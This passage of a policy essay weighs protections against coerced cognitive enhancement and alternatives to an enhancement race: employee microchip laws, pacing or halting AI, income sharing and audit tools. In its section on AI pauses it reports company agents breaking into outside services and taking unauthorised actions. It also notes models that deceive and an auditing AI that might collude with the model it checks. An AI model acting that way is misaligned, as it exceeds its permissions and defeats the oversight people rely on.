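A law against coercing people into enhancement doesn't help those who are unable to enhance themselves. A person with a serious heart condition may have to avoid stimulants, one with a bleeding disorder may be unable to have brain surgery safely, and a third may have no savings to pay for either. An employer would gain nothing by threatening these people, because they couldn't comply, so they lose the job without being coerced.

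Unlike workers who decline an implant, workers who are medically excluded don't have the option of getting one later. In Pew's 2022 survey, 57 percent of respondents expected brain chips to widen the gap between higher and lower earners. Free implants would help people who are poor, but they would leave people who are medically excluded further behind, because more of their rivals would have implants.

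### What the law forbids

Several American states have banned compulsory microchips for employees, even though FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers advancing bill restricting employers from microchipping workers* found no known case of an American company forcing anyone to have one. In 2017, the Wisconsin company Three Square Market offered its employees chips the size of a grain of rice. Fortune (2026) lists 13 states that had passed laws on employee chips before Washington did in March 2026, although LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) counts "at least 11" that prohibited compulsory ones.

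The Washington State Legislature's *Microchipping of Employees* (2026) forbids employers to "request, require, or coerce" an employee to get a microchip for any reason. The ban on requests is important because even a polite request from a boss can feel like a threat. The law also covers job applicants, and workers can sue for damages.

But the law defines a microchip as a device under the skin that holds an identification number and personal information which an external scanner can read or receive. A brain implant might meet that definition, depending on what it stores and transmits, but a pill or a headset wouldn't. The law also exempts devices that treat or prevent a health condition and transmit only the information needed to do so, so a company might try to market an enhancement as protection against mental decline.

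The law also lets employees get a chip on their own initiative, as Employment Law Worldview points out. If chips made people faster, an employer could promote the fastest workers without mentioning chips or breaking the law. Nevada goes further and prohibits workers from getting chipped even voluntarily, according to Tacoma Daily Index. That removes both the coercion and the competition, but it also takes the choice away from workers who want a chip.

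UNESCO's recommendation is one of the few texts that address indirect pressure. It asks states to make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, with consent that workers can withdraw at any time, and to consult workers before introducing it. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it also asks states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and the ban on indirect pressure would be hard to turn into law. A court could order a manager to withdraw a demand, but it couldn't stop unenhanced people from worrying about their rivals. The recommendation also covers only neurotechnology, so it doesn't apply to embryo selection.

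In 2021, Chile amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his brain data. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour and ordered the company to delete the data. The ruling shows that a citizen can enforce these rights against a foreign business, but the case concerned a company's use of brain recordings, not the loss of work to people who had enhanced themselves.

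Neural-data laws elsewhere share this limit. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws, and a bill in the US Congress would create a national framework. Such rules may stop an employer from secretly using brain recordings to choose whom to dismiss, but the employer can still measure how much work people do. TechEthos (2023), a research project on the ethics of new technology, urged the EU to protect people from discrimination based on brain data about their cognitive performance, and to regulate neuroenhancement. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf conclude that coerced enhancement has received much less legal attention than neural-data privacy.

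Disability law comes closest to protecting people who can't enhance. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers with at least 15 workers can't use a requirement that screens out disabled people unless it is necessary for the job, and they must make reasonable adjustments. Someone whose epilepsy ruled out an implant could challenge a rule that every applicant must have one, but she might lose if the employer proved that the job required it. Being unenhanced isn't an impairment, and most people would not want courts to treat it as one, so a healthy person who refuses on principle couldn't rely on this law.

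A separate American law from 2008 bars employers of the same size from using genetic information in hiring, so they can't ask for an applicant's polygenic score. The law would still let them hire an applicant whose parents had selected her embryo for a high score, as long as they judged her by her work.

| Protection | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Can an employer still reward enhanced workers? |
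|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Direct and indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement | Nobody legally; it advises states | Yes, until a state legislates |
| Chile's amendment and ruling | Misuse of brain data | The state and companies | Yes |
| Washington's microchip law, 2026 | Asking or forcing workers to get a chip | Public and private employers | Yes |
| US state neural-data laws | Some uses of brain data without permission | Mostly companies that handle consumer data | Yes |
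| Americans with Disabilities Act | Unnecessary requirements that exclude disabled people | Employers with 15 or more workers | Yes, if this doesn't unlawfully exclude disabled people |

English law may already protect people who refuse enhancement. *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects* cites Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen's argument that a surgeon would not be liable under English law for declining a drug that kept her alert. The right to bodily integrity would normally outweigh the benefits of compulsory medication. But even if a hospital couldn't make the surgeon take the drug, it might give the longest and most prestigious operations to colleagues who took it.

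### What better protection would cost

Governments could ban particular enhancements in particular jobs. In the transport example, an industry-wide ban would free each company from pressure to match the others, much as limits on driving hours do now. The industry would lose whatever extra work the drug made possible, and the authorities would need to test drivers. Bans make most sense when an enhancement mainly helps one competitor beat another. The case for banning a drug for surgeons is much weaker, because if it prevented mistakes, the ban would kill patients.

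AI further weakens the case for job bans. Keeping Bea unenhanced protects Ann from competition with Bea, but not from a machine that can do both their jobs. A ban could even speed up their replacement if an employer would have kept an enhanced worker. Sparrow's broader restriction on enhancements that can't be updated has the same weakness.

Public provision is fairer to poor people. A government could pay for a safe enhancement as it pays for schools, which would make the comparison with literacy more convincing. But it might have to pay again whenever a better version came out. Free access would also increase the pressure on people who object to enhancement, since they could no longer cite the price as their reason for refusing, and it would not help people who can't have the enhancement for health reasons.

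Guaranteeing access without enhancement would help both groups. The cheapest guarantee is a rule that nobody needs an implant to vote, see a doctor, use a bank or deal with the government, which would protect people's standing as citizens. Services would have to keep screens, keyboards and human staff, but this would cost little because most will need them for many years anyway. The rule would be much easier to pass before implants are common than after companies have redesigned their services around them.

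Guaranteeing jobs is harder. Suppose an unenhanced worker produces $50 an hour and an enhanced one produces $55. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, reserving a post for the unenhanced worker on equal terms costs $10,000. If the enhanced worker produces $100 an hour, it costs $100,000, as much as the unenhanced worker produces in the whole year. Most people can refuse enhancement without much help when the advantage is small, but the guarantee becomes very expensive when the advantage is large enough to leave them no real choice. Somebody has to pay for it through lower profits, higher prices or taxes.

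Reserved jobs would also need a test of who counts as unenhanced. Methylphenidate is a treatment for a worker with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder but an enhancement for a colleague who takes it without a diagnosis. An employer could tell them apart only by looking at their medical records, which privacy laws are meant to prevent. Reserving a small number of jobs might work in public services, where taxpayers can share the cost openly, but a government could hardly run the whole labour market this way.

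Washington's ban on requests would be the easiest protection to extend. Other states could copy it and cover any enhancement that isn't medically necessary, including drugs and headsets, with narrow exceptions where other people's lives depend on the enhancement. Employers would lose little, because they could still hire on results. But that means workers who decline would still have to compete with enhanced workers, and they would need income that didn't depend on winning.

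## Slowing AI and other alternatives to the race

One alternative to joining the race is an income that doesn't depend on outcompeting anyone, and another is slowing AI down. In 2026 many of the people who build AI began asking for ways to slow it, though supporters of enhancement often assume that nobody can.

### What people in the industry want

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they wanted governments to be able to slow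 the research if necessary, but didn't call for a stop or a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow it alone.

Pacing AI development is milder than pausing it. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Pacing could help overseers who fear a sudden acceleration, but it wouldn't do much for workers who already can't keep up with AI's current pace.

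Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a fuller plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
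3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He argues that even "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

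In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. An answer would be useful, since the concern about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to a pause that they also observed.

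Altman has moved further from the assumptions behind the merge. In 2017 he thought the process probably couldn't be stopped. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman now propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under such a limit, AI development would have to pause if it got too far ahead, so people wouldn't have to keep pace with it.

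But the limit would rise as people became more capable, so enhancing them could allow more powerful AI. The same could happen without enhancement if regulators counted what people can do with AI's help. A better model would make its users more capable, which would justify a still better model. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure what people can understand and control without help from the AI being limited.

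### What companies have paused and governments have refused

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September. Anthropic also paused some training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its models, but Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

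In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks.

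A short wait could add up if it applied to every new model. If a company normally needs 90 days to get from one model to the next and can't make progress while it waits, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16 percent, and a 90-day wait would double it. In practice, staff could keep working with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

AI companies deciding whether to slow down voluntarily face the same problem as two workers deciding whether to enhance themselves. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Outside evaluators can help by showing each company whether the others are keeping their promises. Mowshowitz says companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

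Governments have so far refused a general slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, commentator Alberto's account of the response to Amodei's first essay, reports that Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. The US has since set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord encourages companies to accept outside evaluators, but neither measure limits how fast AI improves.

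The United States might be able to start slowing AI without waiting for China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and expanding it into an international agreement. Slowing the American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This lessens the concern that a rival would take the lead, though the effect would weaken as Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

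Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Agar thinks people overestimate how much happier new technology will make them because they get used to each improvement, an effect he calls hedonic normalization (summarised by the Lifeboat Foundation). That may be true of faster gadgets, but it doesn't apply to patients who die before a cure arrives. Supporters of pacing therefore have to show that it prevents more harm than the delay causes, which is easier for a delay of two years than for one of twenty.

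### Enhancing people while AI development stops

Yudkowsky and Soares combine two positions that usually belong to opposing camps. They want AI development to stop and they want humans to become more intelligent. On If Anyone Builds It, they argue that even if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster. They want smarter people to solve the problem of AI, not to compete with it. Their reasoning is roughly this:

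1. People don't yet know how to build a superintelligence safely.
2. If development continues, somebody may build one before anyone finds out.
3. More intelligent people would have a better chance of finding out.
4. So humanity should halt development and use the time to enhance people, among other things.

Under this plan, researchers only need to meet a fixed standard, because the problem of building safe AI gets no harder during a complete halt.

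The trouble is how long the halt would have to last. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a timetable there, but we can roughly estimate one from the delays of the genetic methods. The figures in the table are for researchers who start work at 25 and need ten years to solve the problem. The second column also depends on scientists being able to make much larger genetic changes safely by 2036, which is a guess.

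| | Embryo selection now | Much stronger methods by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents choose or alter the embryo | 2026 | 2036 |
| Child is born | 2027 | 2037 |
| Child turns 25 | 2052 | 2062 |
| Ten years of research are complete | 2062 | 2072 |
| Length of a halt starting in 2026 | 36 years | 46 years |

Amodei's "extra year or two" would end before these children could read. He proposes a short delay because he thinks today's researchers mostly need time with today's models, which would mean nobody has to wait for a smarter generation. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem may need smarter people, and if they are right, pacing will probably end too soon.

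Small average gains can matter more for research than for ordinary work, because they increase the number of exceptional people. Suppose embryo selection added five IQ points to each of 100,000 children from a population with an average IQ of 100. The number scoring above 145 would rise from about 135 to about 380. But about 130 million babies are born worldwide each year, and on the same curve roughly 175,000 of them would score above 145 without any selection. Finding and educating more of those children would do far more for research than selecting 100,000 embryos, and wouldn't require anyone to change the next generation's genes.

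Supporters of the plan therefore need much larger gains than embryo selection now offers. The Berkeley Genomics Project promotes research on stronger genetic methods, partly in the hope that more intelligent people could deal with the danger from AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the project after working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads.

Companies such as Conception, Nucleus and Herasight are developing some of the same technology for other reasons, and they can make money without a halt to AI development. Their research could still help Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, but parents who buy a test mostly want a healthy or clever child, and that child may not go on to work on AI safety.

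### Why a halt might end too early

A halt that began in 2026 and lasted 36 years would have to survive nine American presidential terms and any changes of leadership in China. Any government that suspected another of cheating would be tempted to restart its own programme. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about international restraint but warns against ruling it out, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. It also notes that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. A disaster might quickly create the political will for a halt, but sustaining it for decades after memory of the disaster had faded would be harder.

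Limiting computers alone probably wouldn't be enough. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms had the same effect as another threefold increase. Together, with 4.5 as the middle value, they make 4.5 × 3, or 13.5-fold growth. If dangerous AI was five years away at that rate and governments froze the growth in computing power, better algorithms alone would get there in

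5 × (log 13.5 ÷ log 3) ≈ 12 years.

The freeze would gain about seven years. It would gain 20 only if dangerous AI were about 15 years away without it. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms, or shorter if AI systems took over the research. A halt that lasted until enhanced children grew up would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms too, and inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a new data centre.

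Smarter people might also speed up AI. They could secretly design better algorithms during a halt, then work for whichever company paid most once it ended. Intelligence alone doesn't keep people from advancing AI. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories are probably among the most capable people in the field, and they worry about how fast AI research might go, yet they work for the companies doing it. As with implants for researchers, enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety research more than other AI research.

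The plan faces a moral objection even if it works. Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, and a child selected to solve humanity's AI problem seems to be a means to that end. Parents can answer that they would love the child for her own sake and let her become a violinist. This is a good answer, but it makes the plan less dependable, because the more freedom the children have, the fewer will work on AI safety. A government that wanted to be sure of its researchers would have to pressure them from an early age. Enhancing consenting adults would avoid this problem and shorten the wait, but no existing method makes healthy adults much better at research.

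### Work that people value because a person does it

Agar proposes what he calls a social economy, in which people keep the jobs where feelings matter, alongside a digital economy that runs on efficiency. He thinks societies should reject some automation even where it would be more efficient.

To do this, a society could require a human nurse on every hospital ward, pay for more teachers, or let customers choose and hope that enough of them prefer people. Each approach costs money, but cheap machines could free some up. If AI halved the price of a family's food, transport and insurance, the family could spend the savings on music lessons or care for an elderly parent. People would need an income to spend, so the social economy works best if many of them share in what the machines produce.

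It also has limits. A laid-off programmer may make a poor nurse and hate the job. Customers may care less about human minds than Agar expects, especially if they grow up with chatbots that are always patient. Some jobs would survive only because the law forbade cheaper alternatives, which could make the work feel like a favour to the worker.

The social economy helps people stay employable, and it can protect their sense of agency and standing if others really want what they do. It doesn't help them understand or control AI. Radical enhancement could harm this kind of work, since a patient who wants a nurse with a mind like her own may not want one who thinks like a machine.

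### Sharing what AI earns

People who lose their wages could receive part of the wealth that AI creates. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Wage insurance usually pays part of the difference when someone moves to a worse-paid job. If a programmer's pay fell from $90,000 a year to $50,000 and the insurance covered half the loss, she would get $20,000 a year. This kind of insurance works well when AI changes which jobs people do, but it pays nothing to someone who can't find another job.

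Capital accounts give people investments, so they have income whether or not they work. At a 5 percent return, an account would have to hold $600,000 to pay $30,000 a year, and 100 million such accounts would need $60 trillion, more than a government could set aside from ordinary taxes. It could start with small accounts and add to them as AI companies grew, or it could tax the companies' profits and pay people directly. Either way, the payments can replace most people's wages only if AI makes the economy much richer, which would also have to happen for AI to replace most workers.

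These policies need legislation, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings*. Delays could leave people without income for years. Still, a law that took ten years to pass would come into force long before a child selected as an embryo in 2026 got her first job.

Sharing income makes employability less important, though it doesn't keep anyone employable. It also gives people more freedom to pursue their own plans and to refuse an implant an employer wants them to have. But it doesn't give them a say over AI, and someone who depends on a monthly payment from a few very profitable companies has little bargaining power.

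### Better tools instead of altered people

Governments could also pay for tools that help people understand AI, which is close to what Engelbart wanted in 1962. An auditor might use software that searches thousands of agents' messages for signs of deception, or software that shows which parts of a model are active when it lies. Developers can give an improved version to every auditor on the same day and withdraw it if it proves faulty.

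Tools are useful only to people who are allowed to use them and report what they find. A more intelligent evaluator would still have faced the restrictions that METR's staff worked under at Anthropic. The easiest way to improve oversight may therefore be a law that gives evaluators access to training records and protects them when they report their findings.

Governments could also write into law the kind of limit that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes, by forbidding a company to train a more powerful model until evaluators can reliably inspect its current one. This would give companies a reason to improve inspection tools, but also to exaggerate how well those tools work, so somebody independent would have to test them.

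If an auditing tool is itself an AI system, it may share the blind spots of the model it audits, or even cooperate with that model. Enhanced auditors might notice a flaw that the tool's designers had missed, which is a reason to support moderate enhancement if it becomes safe and effective. But audits shouldn't wait for enhancement, because unenhanced auditors with better tools and more authority could start now.

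### How the options compare

| Option | Staying employable | Understanding AI | Controlling AI | Agency and standing | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing AI | Delays job losses | Gives researchers more time | Helps, if safeguards improve in that time | Gives the public time to decide | Companies keeping to limits that outsiders can check |
| A long halt | Protects jobs that existing AI can't do | Lets researchers catch up with existing models | Prevents more dangerous AI while it lasts | Keeps major decisions with people | An agreement that major powers enforce for decades |
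| A halt with genetic enhancement | Same as a halt | Might add more from the 2050s | Might help make later AI safe | Could burden children with a task they didn't choose | A halt of about 36 years or more, and much larger gains than today's |
| Agar's social economy | Yes, in some jobs | No | No | Yes, if others value the work | Customers or laws that favour human workers |
| Sharing AI income | No, but replaces lost wages | No | No | Helps people pursue their own plans | A richer economy and a government that keeps paying |
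| External tools | Helps until rivals have the same tools | Yes | Only if overseers have authority | Little direct effect | Access to AI companies and tools that models can't fool |
| Enhancement with today's methods | Slight help at best | Slight help at best | No added authority | Unnecessary for either | Small laboratory gains carrying over to real work |
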